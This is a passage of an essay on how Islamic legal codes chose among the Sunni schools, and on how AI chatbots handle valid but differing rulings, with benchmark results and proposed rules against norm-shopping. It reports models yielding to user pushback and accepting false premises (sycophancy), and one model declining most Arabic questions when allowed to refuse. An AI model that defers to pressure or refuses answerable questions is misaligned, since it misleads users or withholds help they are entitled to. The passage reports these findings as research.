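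Egypt's Law No. 25 of 1920 adopted Maliki rules on husbands who failed to support their wives and on husbands who vanished, including the judge's search and the four-year wait. In 1929 the legislature kept the four-year wait for men who disappeared in circumstances that made death likely, but let the judge decide how long to wait for anyone else.

The 1929 law also let a wife seek a divorce if her husband stayed away for a year without good reason, even if he had left property to support her. In Mamluk Cairo, such property would have ruled out the quicker release.

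According to Makhlouf, legislators gradually considered a wider range of opinions. In the *Mejelle* they mostly chose among Hanafi opinions, and in the 1917 law they treated the other three Sunni schools as alternatives. Egypt's 1929 law also used opinions from outside the four schools. From about 1940 legislators increasingly combined parts of different doctrines in a single rule.

An Egyptian law of 1946 shows how far legislators could adapt earlier jurists' opinions. If a man's son dies before him, the son's children normally inherit nothing from their grandfather as long as another of his sons is alive. The legislature kept this rule but treated the grandfather as having left these children a bequest of up to a third of his estate, even if he had not. Makhlouf traces the compulsory bequest partly to Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century Andalusian jurist who thought bequests to some relatives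 obligatory, and partly to the Ibadis, a small branch of Islam that is neither Sunni nor Shi'i. The legislators took the idea from these sources but decided themselves who should receive the bequest and how much.

### Thanawi and the wives of British India

Courts in British India applied Hanafi law to most Muslims, which gave a wife almost no ground for ending her marriage except her husband's impotence. Some women escaped by leaving Islam, because the courts held that a wife's apostasy dissolved her marriage. Ashraf Ali Thanawi had once issued the same opinion, but Sabreen reports that he changed it as more women used apostasy to end their marriages.

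Thanawi set out his new position in a 1931 book whose title means roughly "The Effective Device for the Helpless Wife". He followed a minority of Hanafi jurists who held that apostasy did not end a marriage. This removed the only way many women had to leave a marriage, so he let them seek a judicial divorce on Maliki grounds, which included a husband's cruelty, failure to provide support and long absence.

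Thanawi consulted Maliki scholars in Medina, who could tell him how the rules worked together and which conditions mattered. A Muslim judge had to dissolve the marriage, but many judges in India were British or Hindu. Maliki law allows a group of upright Muslims to act where there is no suitable judge. Thanawi therefore borrowed the Maliki procedure along with the release from marriage, as al-Zarkashi had said a borrower must.

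Muhammad Ahmad Kazmi, of the scholars' association Jamiat Ulama-e-Hind, then took a bill to the central legislature, which passed it as the Dissolution of Muslim Marriages Act 1939. Under the Act a wife can obtain a divorce if:

- nobody has known her husband's whereabouts for four years
- he has failed to support her for two years
- he has received a prison sentence of seven years or more
- he has treated her cruelly.

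It lists several other grounds and allows any further ground that Muslim law recognises. It also provides that leaving Islam does not by itself dissolve a woman's marriage. Like Thanawi, the legislators removed this way of ending a marriage while giving women others.

They did not keep all his conditions. Kazmi's bill had reserved these cases for Muslim judges, but the legislature removed the clause, which disappointed many of the scholars who had supported the bill. The 1939 Act also changed the four-year rule. Suppose a woman's husband has been missing for ten years when she goes to court. Under the Maliki procedure she must still wait four years after the judge's search, but under the Act the ten years already count, so the court can grant her a decree at once. The decree takes effect six months later unless her husband appears and is ready to resume the marriage.

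This looks like concession-hunting by al-Zarkashi's test. Sabreen's statement that the Act applied Maliki divorce law to all Indian Muslims is also too simple. But the court must notify the husband's heirs, who can say if they have heard from him. The Maliki search was meant to establish whether anyone could find the man, and ten years of silence, confirmed by his family, is reasonable evidence that nobody can find him.

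### Pakistan and Indonesia

Pakistan inherited the 1939 Act, and its judges have since made their own choices among the schools. In 1967 the Supreme Court decided that a wife could end her marriage without her husband's consent by giving up her marriage payment. The court reasoned, in a passage Sabreen quotes, that the founders of the schools never claimed their opinions were final, and it pointed out that Hanafi judges already used the Maliki rule for missing husbands. The court thus turned a concession that Hanafi jurists had made for one kind of hardship into an argument for choosing among the schools generally, as al-Maziri had feared when he refused to make exceptions.

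Sabreen argues that laws choosing among existing opinions cause less controversy than laws based on fresh interpretation. Her example of fresh interpretation is a section of Pakistan's 1961 family ordinance that makes a divorce ineffective until the husband notifies a local council. In 2000, the Federal Shariat Court declared the section contrary to the Quran and the Prophet's practice. The comparison with the 1939 Act is suggestive, but leading scholars had campaigned for that Act, whereas a military government issued the 1961 ordinance over many scholars' objections. This difference may explain as much of the controversy as the method does.

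Most Indonesian Muslims follow the Shafi'i school. The country's Compilation of Islamic Law, which religious courts have used since 1991, follows Shafi'i doctrine on some questions and departs from all four schools on others. *Situating Classical Legal Methodology in a Modern Context* (Khairi, 2025) finds that its drafters wanted to accommodate local culture and modern conditions as well as to make the law easier. For example, adopted children are not heirs in Islamic law, but the Compilation gives them a compulsory bequest of up to a third of the estate. Egypt had designed the compulsory bequest for orphaned grandchildren.

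### Were legislators entitled to choose?

Critics say that modern legislators chose rulings in a way that jurists had forbidden to believers. Makhlouf reports that most classical jurists let people choose freely between rulings only after weighing the evidence had failed to show which was stronger. Legislators often began with the result they wanted and looked for a jurist who supported it. Ihsan Yilmaz, whom Makhlouf cites, adds that individual Muslims had the right to select a ruling from another school in a particular case, but that this gave governments no power to change the law for everyone. A wife who borrows a Maliki rule takes responsibility for her own choice, but a statute imposes the rule even on people who think it wrong.

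Critics also argue that a rule loses its justification when legislators separate it from the doctrine around it. Jamaludin, Buang and Purkon (2024) report in *Talfīq as A Method for Legal Solutions in Contemporary Islamic Law* that traditional scholars distrusted the modern reforms because most came from ruling elites under Western influence.

Ibrahim and other defenders reply that choosing among the schools was not a modern invention. His survey of Cairo's courts shows families doing it long before there were codes. This answers the charge of novelty better than Yilmaz's objection, since those families chose for themselves. A closer precedent for the codes is Muslim rulers' power to tell judges which doctrine to apply. The Mamluk sultans did so by decree, though they kept each judge within his own school.

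Defenders also appeal to public need. The Ottomans might otherwise have adopted the French code, and some Indian wives were giving up their religion to escape their husbands. Sabreen argues that choosing among the opinions of Muslim jurists is better than abandoning Islamic law altogether. She wants jurists to do the choosing, because members of parliament are not qualified to evaluate religious opinions.

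A further defence is that a statute has to be general. A mufti can ask whether this wife is destitute or can bear to wait, but legislators cannot question every future wife, so they have to consider what most women in her position need. Their rule also binds people before anyone knows who will benefit. The landowner who got both fields by switching between Hanafi and Maliki law could not have done so under a single code.

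This makes norm-shopping harder for litigants, but legislators can still shop among the schools for the policy they prefer on each question. Their opponents can be just as selective. *Dilemma of Applying Islamic Sharia'a through Takhayur and Talfiq Principles* (Ahmed, 2016) describes the dispute over an Egyptian law of 2000 that let a wife end her marriage without her husband's consent. Opponents defended the earlier family law as more Islamic, although legislators had also made that law by choosing among the schools.

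The complaint that legislatures dropped the conditions attached to a rule seems stronger than the complaint about who chose the rule, because rulers had long had some power to decide which doctrine the courts applied. But a legislature that adopts the Maliki four-year waiting period without the search that Maliki doctrine requires owes people an explanation of what replaces the search, and citing Maliki approval doesn't provide one.

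### What the codes cost

Courts became less able to adapt the law to the person in front of them. In Mamluk Cairo, some judges would release a wife from her marriage if her husband had left her without support for six months. Under the Indian Act, a wife must show two years without support. But the Act gives her the same right in every court, whereas a wife in Cairo had to know which judge to ask.

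Legislators could restore some flexibility, as Egypt did in 1929 when it let judges decide how long to wait for some missing men. Isserles had done something similar by printing the competing customs beside Karo's text.

A fixed rule for choosing among authorities can also stop working well over time. In 1926 Nahdlatul Ulama, now Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, adopted a ranking much like Karo's for disputes among Shafi'i jurists. Its scholars were to follow al-Nawawi and al-Rafi'i where the two agreed, then al-Nawawi alone, then al-Rafi'i, then the majority, then the most learned jurist and finally the most pious. Makhlouf objects that this ranked scholars without considering their evidence or the public benefit, and that it was poorly suited to new problems. In 1992 the organisation let its scholars choose collectively among the older opinions, and reason from the school's methods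 where the old books didn't cover a question.

Codes did not always provide the certainty that was meant to make up for these losses. The Egyptian reformer Muhammad Abduh (died 1905) argued that a code drawn from several schools would let litigants know in advance which opinion applied. But Egypt's penal code exempts some acts that Islamic law permits, and Ahmed finds that the country's highest criminal court has sometimes ranked Islamic law above the code's text and sometimes below it. This left lawyers unsure how much weight the schools' opinions still carried, even though they no longer had to ask which school governed a case.

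## How do AI systems answer when valid rulings differ?

Many Muslims now put questions of religious law to AI chatbots. Suppose a woman tells one that her husband has been missing for six years and asks whether she may remarry. The chatbot could give one school's ruling as if it were the only one, set out the rulings of all four schools, or ask which school she follows. Al-Qarafi would have found out where she came from before he answered. Since 2025 researchers have tested how the language models behind these chatbots handle such questions, nearly always using Islamic law. Most of the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that researchers put to many models and mark in the same way.

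### Which school does a model choose by default?

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar et al., 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions about the Quran, the reports of Muhammad and Islamic law. Of the law questions, 800 named no school and had four correct options, one for each Sunni school. The researchers recorded which school's answer each model picked, reasoning that a model with no preference would pick each school about 25 per cent of the time.

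Gemini 3 Flash split its answers almost evenly among the schools of law, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6 per cent of the time. Models built for Arabic leaned towards the Hanafi answer, choosing it 32 to 33 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that these models learned from texts from the Gulf, where they say Hanafi law predominates. That explanation is unlikely, because Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali.

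The paper's statistics also contradict each other. With 26 models, a few will look biased by chance, so the researchers set a stricter threshold for significance and reported that only Claude Opus 4.5 passed it. They used the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far a set of counts departs from an even split. The threshold works out at about 14.9, and Opus scored 16.06. But if GPT-5.1 gave 35.6 per cent of 800 answers to one school, it must have scored at least 48, even if it divided the rest equally. The Arabic models would also pass, with scores of at least 20. If Opus gave 800 answers too, its score would mean that no school got more than about 31 per cent of them, so it would have favoured any one school less than GPT-5.1 did.

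The figures would be consistent with each other if they came from 250 or fewer answers per model. In that case, GPT-5.1's preference for Hanbali answers might be chance. If they came from all 800, the preference is real, and the paper is wrong to dismiss it.

### Is an even split the right target?

The researchers told each model to select "the correct answer" and reply with only a letter, so no model could point out that the schools disagree or ask which one the questioner followed, as a good mufti would. The test therefore shows which answer a model gives when it has to choose, but not how it would answer the same question in an ordinary conversation.

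Some of the four options also sometimes share a verdict. In the paper's sample question, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian. The marriage is valid under the Hanafi option and invalid under the other three, which are worded slightly differently. A model that picked at random would pick "invalid" three times out of four.

An even split could also harm an individual user. A model that answers one question by Shafi'i law and the next by Maliki law would count as unbiased, but a man who asked it first about wiping his head and later about touching a woman could end up with the ablution that neither school accepts. A model that always gave the Hanafi answer would look extremely biased on this test, but it would never combine schools.

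For one person, then, keeping to one school and naming it matters more than balance. Balance matters more across a whole population, because if millions of people ask the same model without naming a school, even a modest tilt toward Hanbali rulings could lead many Malikis to follow them without knowing it.

Abdelaal and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to choose more evenly, and they suggest that better reasoning may reduce the skew. But all four answers are correct, so there is no good reason to prefer one, and an even split may only mean that the model chose arbitrarily.

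### Can models state the ruling of a named school?

If a user does name her school, the model has to know that school's ruling. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) tested this with a benchmark called FiqhQA. It has 120 questions, mostly about worship, each asked once for each of the four Sunni schools, in both Arabic and English. One question is whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Shafi'is and Hanbalis say yes, and the Hanafis and Malikis say no.

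The table gives the share of fully correct answers for the three best models. The columns for the separate schools are for English. Fanar is a Qatari model built for Arabic and English.

| Model | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki | All schools, English | All schools, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 49% | 41% | 37% | 46% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 42% | 36% | 34% | 41% | 26% |
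| Fanar | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% | 37% | 28% |

GPT-4o was much less likely to give a fully correct answer in English to a Maliki than to a Hanafi. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material. Their figures show a gap nearly as large for Gemini, although they report none. All three models did worse in Arabic, even though the questions were originally in Arabic and had been translated into English.

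The low scores overstate how often the models were wrong. An answer could be marked only partly correct for adding correct information the question didn't ask for, and in English only 17 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were completely wrong. GPT-4o also marked the answers and had drafted the questions and reference answers, which people then checked, so its narrow lead over the other models is weak evidence that it performs better.

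The researchers also told the three models to answer "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. Gemini declined 90 per cent of the questions in Arabic and got about 1 per cent wrong, but in English it declined 20 per cent and got 40 per cent wrong. GPT-4o never declined in English and got about 45 per cent wrong. These figures come from only 48 questions in each language, but Gemini's results differ so much between the two languages that its refusals are very unlikely to have depended on which questions it could answer correctly.

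Later models are more accurate, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 89 per cent on the law questions in IslamicMMLU that had one right answer. But a common mistake was to give the ruling of a different school from the one named in the question.

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 718 questions drawn from 38 legal texts of seven schools, two of them Shi'i. GPT-5 did best of nine models, with 67.65 per cent correct. However, this score is weak evidence of how a model handles disagreement. The largest group of questions, 267 in all, asks whether a particular book discusses a particular concept. Only five questions are meant to compare schools, and the published example compares Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf, who belonged to the same school. The overall score is a plain average of 13 types of question, so each of those five questions is worth about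 1.5 percentage points, close to GPT-5's two-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Models do best when the question writer removes the disagreement first. *IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) names the book, author or school wherever scholars differed, so that each question has a definite answer. On a sample of 148 questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.90 out of 1, against 0.75 for a panel of Islamic studies specialists. But the law questions draw on six books, all by Shafi'i authors, so a model could do well on them while knowing little about the other schools.

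Companies have released newer models since all these tests, and those models would probably score higher. But a model that can state all four rulings correctly still needs a way to choose which one to give a woman who has named no school, so newer models may not handle her question any better.

### What happens when the user pushes back?

A user who dislikes a ruling can argue with it, rephrase the question or claim to follow another school. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives in to what a user seems to want or believe instead of using good judgment. According to *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models often defer to a user who challenges their answer in the next message.

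IslamicLegalBench includes 51 questions that contain a false statement. One asks how a famous Hanafi work exemplifies Maliki ways of organising the law. According to the paper's abstract, six of the nine models accepted more than 40 per cent of these statements. But the paper's table shows five models above 40 per cent when the prompt included worked examples, and four when it did not. With examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 4 of the 51, GPT-5 accepted 9, and the worst model accepted 44.

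Of these false statements, 45 are about a book's school, author or century. A model that knows who wrote a book might still agree with a user who wrongly says that the Malikis don't require a judge to search for a missing husband. That mistake would matter far more to the man's wife than an error about a book's author.

*JaleesBench* (Kadous, 2026) tested longer exchanges, in which a user asks for spiritual advice and then pushes back. All eight systems gave way when the user insisted or made a personal appeal. A one-page guide to giving good counsel raised the scores of leading general models from below 0.3 to about 0.85. Kadous also leads the project behind the assistant that scored best without the guide, so an independent replication would be useful. *FaithfulBench* (2026) applies a similar method to several faiths. In each of its 49,950 transcripts, a user presents a dilemma and then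 applies one of six kinds of pressure, and judges score the advice against the texts of the user's tradition.

When several rulings are valid, a chatbot should sometimes change its answer. If it has given the missing man's wife the Hanafi rule and she replies that she is a Maliki, it should change its answer, but not merely because she says the answer is wrong. A personal appeal is harder to judge, because real hardship is what allowed Hanafi muftis to use the Maliki rule. They accepted it as a reason if a wife had no money and nobody to support her, so a model trained to ignore all such appeals would be stricter than they were.

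*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that sycophancy is closely connected to a model's useful ability to take in new information during a conversation, so training that reduces one may weaken the other. A model trained to be less sycophantic might also give less weight to a woman's statement about which legal school she follows.

None of these benchmarks measures norm-shopping. They do not test whether a model gives the Maliki ruling to someone who said earlier that he was a Hanafi, or whether it keeps to one school through a conversation. They also include no case like that of the landowner who switched schools to get both fields, so a model could do well on all of them and still help a user do what he did.

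*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In the study, people in Australia and Britain put everyday questions to six chatbots. When a user said he was confused by conflicting scholars, the chatbots consistently advised him to follow qualified scholars and avoid "fatwa shopping". But they differed on whether Islam allows music. ChatGPT and Gemini tended to say it was allowed under certain conditions, while DeepSeek more often said it was forbidden. Someone who wanted permission could get it by trying another chatbot, which takes far less effort than visiting another mufti.

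Participants in this loose study chose their own chatbots and subscriptions, and Akbar and colleagues based their conclusions on only 25 of their 50 questions because the other answers were incomplete. The study still shows that a chatbot can warn against shopping for rulings but be unable to detect when the user is doing it.

### How do religious chatbots handle disagreement?

Some developers give a chatbot written instructions for answering when valid rulings differ. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sunni assistant that had handled more than 140,000 conversations by March 2026. It searches the Quran, reports about Muhammad, a commentary on the Quran and a legal encyclopedia of about 18,000 pages, and may attribute a ruling to a scholar only if it can point to a reference. The developers instruct it to present the main positions fairly, not to pass off a minority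 opinion as the mainstream one, and not to declare one legitimate position definitively correct. They publish these instructions, so users can check what policy the assistant is supposed to follow.

On IslamicMMLU, Ansari still leaned towards the Shafi'i school. Kadous and colleagues take this as a reminder that even an assistant built to respect disagreement has preferences. But the test required a single-letter answer, which prevented Ansari from following its instructions. Its users may therefore see little of this preference, though it would matter more when someone asks for a quick yes or no.

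The developers have also changed Ansari's language model several times, moving from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's and then to Google's. Different models favour different schools, so a change made for cost or accuracy could alter which rulings users get. By contrast, when a Mamluk sultan replaced a Hanafi chief judge, he appointed another Hanafi.

Other systems avoid the problem by narrowing what they answer. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) surveys about twenty systems. Dubai's religious affairs department launched a "Virtual Ifta" service that answered a fixed set of common questions. In the Grand Mosque in Mecca, robots answer pilgrims in several languages and can connect them to a scholar by video. Al-Nawawi similarly limited what a man who had only memorised a law book could answer.

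WisQu, a chatbot for Shi'i Muslims, draws on Shi'i law. Users of such a system know roughly whose law they are getting, but Ahmad worries that separate chatbots for each group could deepen divisions. He also warns that systems that adapt to users' past preferences may keep showing them opinions they already like. This could amount to hunting for concessions, even if the user never asks for the easiest ruling.

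Much less evidence is available about Jewish and Catholic systems. Abraham, the rabbi who rejects the pluralist reading of "the words of the living God", has an AI assistant on his website that draws on his writings and lectures. Users know whose opinions to expect. But such an assistant can only present rival opinions as fairly as its author has, and Abraham argues for one side in his lectures.

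### What have religious authorities said?

Elmahjub and colleagues summarise statements by several Muslim authorities, who all want qualified scholars to keep control of rulings, but for different reasons. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state's fatwa office, warns that AI cannot tell true content from false. The Indonesian organisation Nahdlatul Ulama forbids chatbots to issue fatwas because they lack a mufti's wisdom and intuition. Iranian clerics have said that robots cannot replace senior clergy.

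The Egyptian objection will weaken if models become more accurate. The Indonesian one may not, because it concerns what kind of adviser can give a ruling. Atif and colleagues make a related point about the saying that a judge who does his best and errs still earns one reward. The reward is for sincere effort, and they doubt that a program that imitates a jurist's answers can make that effort. Sunni law made room for disagreement partly by treating a jurist's honest mistake as blameless. If a chatbot makes the same mistake, it is unclear whose sincere effort would excuse it.

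The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is less restrictive and requires qualified scholars to vet what AI produces on religious matters. This is practical for a fixed list of answers like Dubai's but much harder for Ansari, which writes each answer afresh and averages about 290 conversations a day.

Of the scholars in this summary, only the Malaysians directly address disagreement between schools. They recommend that an AI system either state which legal tradition it follows or present answers from several sources. The first option resembles the practice of the Mamluk courts, and the second is close to Ansari's instructions. Neither option requires the system to ask the missing man's wife which school she follows.

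In 2025, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. Atif and colleagues cite it in support of teaching users about the limits of AI systems, so that users do not rely on them too much.

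## What could AI systems borrow from these traditions, and where does the comparison fail?

Any AI system that serves people with different politics, ethics or customs has to choose among reasonable answers, as a religious chatbot has to choose among schools. Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems serve people whose values reasonably differ.

### Three aims, and what they leave open

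Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed three aims that later papers have largely kept:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

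Suppose the missing man's wife asks whether she may remarry. An Overton answer lists the four schools' waiting periods. A steered answer gives her the Maliki rule if she says she is a Maliki. In a country where nine in ten Muslims are Shafi'is, a distributional model would give the Shafi'i answer nine times in ten, regardless of which school she follows. That is useful for simulating a survey but a poor way to advise her.

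A model that matches a population's overall answers can also be badly wrong about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example in which two groups of equal size choose between two options. Eighty per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other choose the first option. A model that swaps the groups' answers misrepresents both groups but still gets the overall figure of 50 per cent right.

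Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. An answer can pass one test and fail the other, which is why Catholic moralists distinguished between the support an opinion had from arguments and the support it had from authorities. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using surveys with a minimum level of support, or a rule imposed from above, and admit that the choice may be arbitrary. Wu and Bodhwani add that the range of views depends on who proposed and who judged them. Only four of the 70 works they reviewed met their criteria for testing a range of views against human opinion, and all four used a general population rather than a particular country or subgroup. *Reflections and New Directions for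 Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also calls "whose values" an important question that researchers have not addressed.

The three aims also leave open when a person may switch views. Tests of steering compare each answer with the view the user named. A landowner who asks for Hanafi law when he wants his neighbour's field, and for Maliki law when he defends his own purchase, would get a faithful answer both times. A perfectly steerable model would therefore make norm-shopping easy, because users could name whichever view favours them in each case.

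### Judges, precedents and models

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares an AI model to a judge. The model extends the patterns in its training data to a new prompt, as a judge extends the pattern of past decisions to a new case. When those patterns support several answers, the judge and the model both need values to choose among them, and Caputo asks whose values these should be.

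Comparing models to judges explains well how both fill gaps, but it is weaker on accountability. A judge can name the precedent she followed, and a litigant can argue that she misread it, but people can seldom trace a model's answer to particular training texts. A chatbot's answer about an inheritance also binds nobody, so it is closer to a mufti's legal opinion than to a judge's ruling, although Caputo writes that models are already acting like judges. The comparison to judges fits better when an AI agent acts on its answer, for example by paying out the inheritance.

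An earlier paper by Caputo (2024), *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about principles still agree about a particular case. For instance, when a man wipes only a little of his head and ignores a touch, Shafi'is and Malikis both call his prayer void, but for different reasons. Caputo makes a proposal that still needs testing. When people choose a principle for an AI system, such as fairness, a model would generate examples of it, and the people would mark which ones fit what they meant. Researchers could then look for cases on which people with different principles agree. Caputo criticises an Anthropic project that let members of the public vote on a model's principles, because the majority's choices prevailed even where large minorities disagreed.

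Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) deal more directly with the choice between laws in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. An AI system could follow the law of the place where it operates, or of the place where its servers, its developer, its user or the people it affects are located. They ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to decide, and leave the question open. In Cairo the sultan settled such questions by appointing the judges and telling each which doctrine to apply.

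### What two developers have published

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude may answer within a framework if it is clear from context. For example, it can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, which the user can ask about separately. Al-Qarafi relayed other schools' rulings on a similar basis. On political and social topics, Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where people lack a factual or moral consensus. Anthropic admits that the ethics it aims for is not fully neutral between philosophical positions.

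The constitution also distinguishes choices that affect only the user from choices that affect others. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's decisions about matters within their own purview, even risky ones. When a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect everyone else.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains something closer to a rule on switching. If a user's later instruction contradicts an earlier one, the later one prevails, so a user who asks for Hanafi law and then for Shafi'i law gets Shafi'i law. This default is sensible because people often correct themselves, but it does not distinguish a correction from norm-shopping.

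OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values when instructions do not cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports new guidance on using conversations and memories to work out what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI says the models people use do not yet fully follow the document.

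### One estate, two gifts

The six rules below are extrapolated from the religious traditions. Parts of several also appear in published work on AI alignment. The benchmarks for religious chatbots do not test the rules, so the case for them rests on argument and the historical record.

An example shows the effect of each rule. A father dies, leaving a son and a daughter as his only heirs. Some years earlier, while in good health, he told his son he was giving him a car and told his daughter he was giving her gold. Each gift was worth $30,000, and each child took the gift at once, without waiting for his permission. Abu Hanifa considers such a gift complete. Al-Shafi'i requires the giver's permission, so in his view the car and the gold still belonged to the father when he died. All four schools give a son twice a daughter's share, so the son receives two-thirds of the estate.

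The son uses an AI assistant to settle the estate. He asks it for the Hanafi rule on the car, which makes the car his, and then for the Shafi'i rule on the gold, which returns the gold to the estate.

| Rule for the car | Rule for the gold | Son receives | Daughter receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Hanafi | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Shafi'i | Shafi'i | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Hanafi | Shafi'i | $50,000 | $10,000 |
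| Shafi'i | Hanafi | $20,000 | $40,000 |

By switching, the son gets $10,000 more than if he applied the Shafi'i rule to both gifts, and $20,000 more than if he applied the Hanafi rule to both. The assistant has described each school correctly.

### A bounded list of recognised views

Sunni jurists respected only the rulings of recognised schools and jurists, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy allows a concession only if scholars recognise the opinion behind it. An assistant could keep a similar list of the views it presents as established, with a source for each. Alignment researchers already support much of this. Sorensen and colleagues want people to be able to steer models to many perspectives within an acceptable range. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring what share of the views people support appears in a model's answer, and what share of the views in the answer has people's support.

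A list of accepted opinions favours those already on it and can exclude one that later gains acceptance. The Mamluk authorities jailed Ibn Taymiyya for an opinion on divorce oaths that Egypt largely adopted six centuries later. The way an assistant divides up the opinions can also distort their influence. Wu and Bodhwani observe that if every perspective gets equal weight, splitting one into two increases its influence. For example, an assistant that listed Abu Hanifa's opinion separately from his student's would make Hanafi law look more widely held than it is.

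The Mishnah records losing opinions alongside the law, which suggests a way to soften the first problem. An assistant can explain a rejected view to anyone who asks, as long as it says that the view was rejected. The list would help against a son who claimed that daughters inherit nothing, but it would not stop the son in the estate example, because both of his rules come from recognised schools.

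### One view within one transaction

Rabbi Sheizvi's test, which requires the same answer to the same question, is easier for an assistant to apply than the Muslim critics' demand that one school accept the whole act. Once the son has used the Hanafi rule for one gift taken without permission, the assistant would apply it to every such gift in the estate.

Followers of both schools would also agree that the son's division is wrong. A Hanafi would say the gold belongs to the daughter, and a Shafi'i would say the car does not belong to the son. This is an incompletely theorized agreement of the kind Caputo describes, and it lets the assistant object without favouring either school.

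It is hard to decide what counts as one transaction, and jurists never settled the question. If the siblings divide their father's house a year later, it is unclear whether that belongs to the same transaction. A strict rule could also bind someone to a school they started with by mistake. Defining a transaction narrowly, as the same legal question between the same people about the same estate, avoids the worst of these problems. The son could still change schools, but he would have to change for both gifts at once.

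This rule prevents only part of the abuse. The son can still choose Shafi'i law for both gifts to get $40,000 instead of $30,000.

### A stated reason for switching

The rabbis let a questioner consult a second sage if she told him the first sage's answer. An assistant could likewise remind the son that he used the Hanafi rule for the car and ask why the gold is different.

He may have a good answer, such as that his father told his sister to leave the gold where it was. The gifts would then differ in fact, and he would not have switched norms. Or he may say that his father was a Shafi'i, but that is also a reason to use Shafi'i law for the car.

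He can also lie, and Anthropic accepts that Claude usually cannot verify what users say about themselves. It still wants Claude to consider their reasons, partly because someone who gives a false reason takes on some responsibility for the result. A false reason can also hurt the person who gives it, as when the son pretends that his father was a Shafi'i and loses his claim to the whole car.

A stronger objection is that the question is intrusive, because most people who switch norms, such as a cook who asks for a kosher recipe on Monday and a halal one on Tuesday, owe nobody an explanation. The assistant therefore needs some way to tell when to ask.

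### Stricter treatment where someone else pays

Catholic probabilists gave people more freedom over their own fasting than over debts to others. An assistant could similarly answer freely about a user's own prayers and diet, and ask for consistency and reasons only when the answer takes something from another person. Al-Shatibi would have objected, since he wanted people to have good reasons in worship too.

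Published work supports paying attention to the sister, though not this particular rule. Anthropic's comparison with a contractor suggests taking her into account. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat a group as a legitimate stakeholder if a decision materially affects its welfare, rights or responsibilities, which would include the heirs to an estate.

However, "stricter" is ambiguous when two people want opposite things. The Hanafi rule favours the daughter and the Shafi'i rule favours the son, so an assistant that always gave the strict ruling would first have to decide which sibling to be strict with. It makes more sense to be strict about the reason for choosing a rule. The assistant would look for a reason that both siblings could have accepted before they knew who would gain, such as that their father followed that school. If it found none, it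 could calculate the result under each school and suggest that the son show both results to his sister.

Current models may not notice that such a case needs special care. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts in which aims conflicted, stakeholders disagreed or important information was missing, and collected 364 responses from four models. By their criteria, only 13.7 per cent of the responses handled the problem properly, or 27.2 per cent counting partial successes. They designed the prompts to expose this weakness, so the figures do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

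### Saying which view is in use

In the Talmud's account, the House of Shammai told the House of Hillel about marriages that were a problem only under Hillel's rule. Al-Qarafi named the school whose ruling he relayed. An assistant can name the school and disclose the disagreement in one sentence, by saying that the gift is complete in Hanafi law but that Shafi'is disagree.

Users often cannot work out the norm from the answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models that make decisions under organisations' policies and found that, in one domain, models reached similar accuracy despite differing greatly in how faithfully they applied a policy. Similarly, the Hanafi and Shafi'i rules about permission give the same result whenever the recipient had permission to take the gift, so an assistant could answer many questions about gifts correctly before anyone saw which rule it was using.

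Telling the son about the disagreement may make matters worse, because he learns which school to ask for next. His sister needs the information more, but she is not in the conversation, so the assistant should put the disclosure where she will see it. If it drafts the statement of the estate, it can write the name of the school beside each asset, and she can ask why the car and the gold are listed under different schools. If the son wants the names removed to keep her from noticing, he is asking for a misleading document, which Anthropic does not want Claude to produce.

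This is probably the most practical of the six rules, because the assistant only has to report which rule it used. It does not have to know which school the son really follows or judge his motives.

### Leaving general choices to an accountable body

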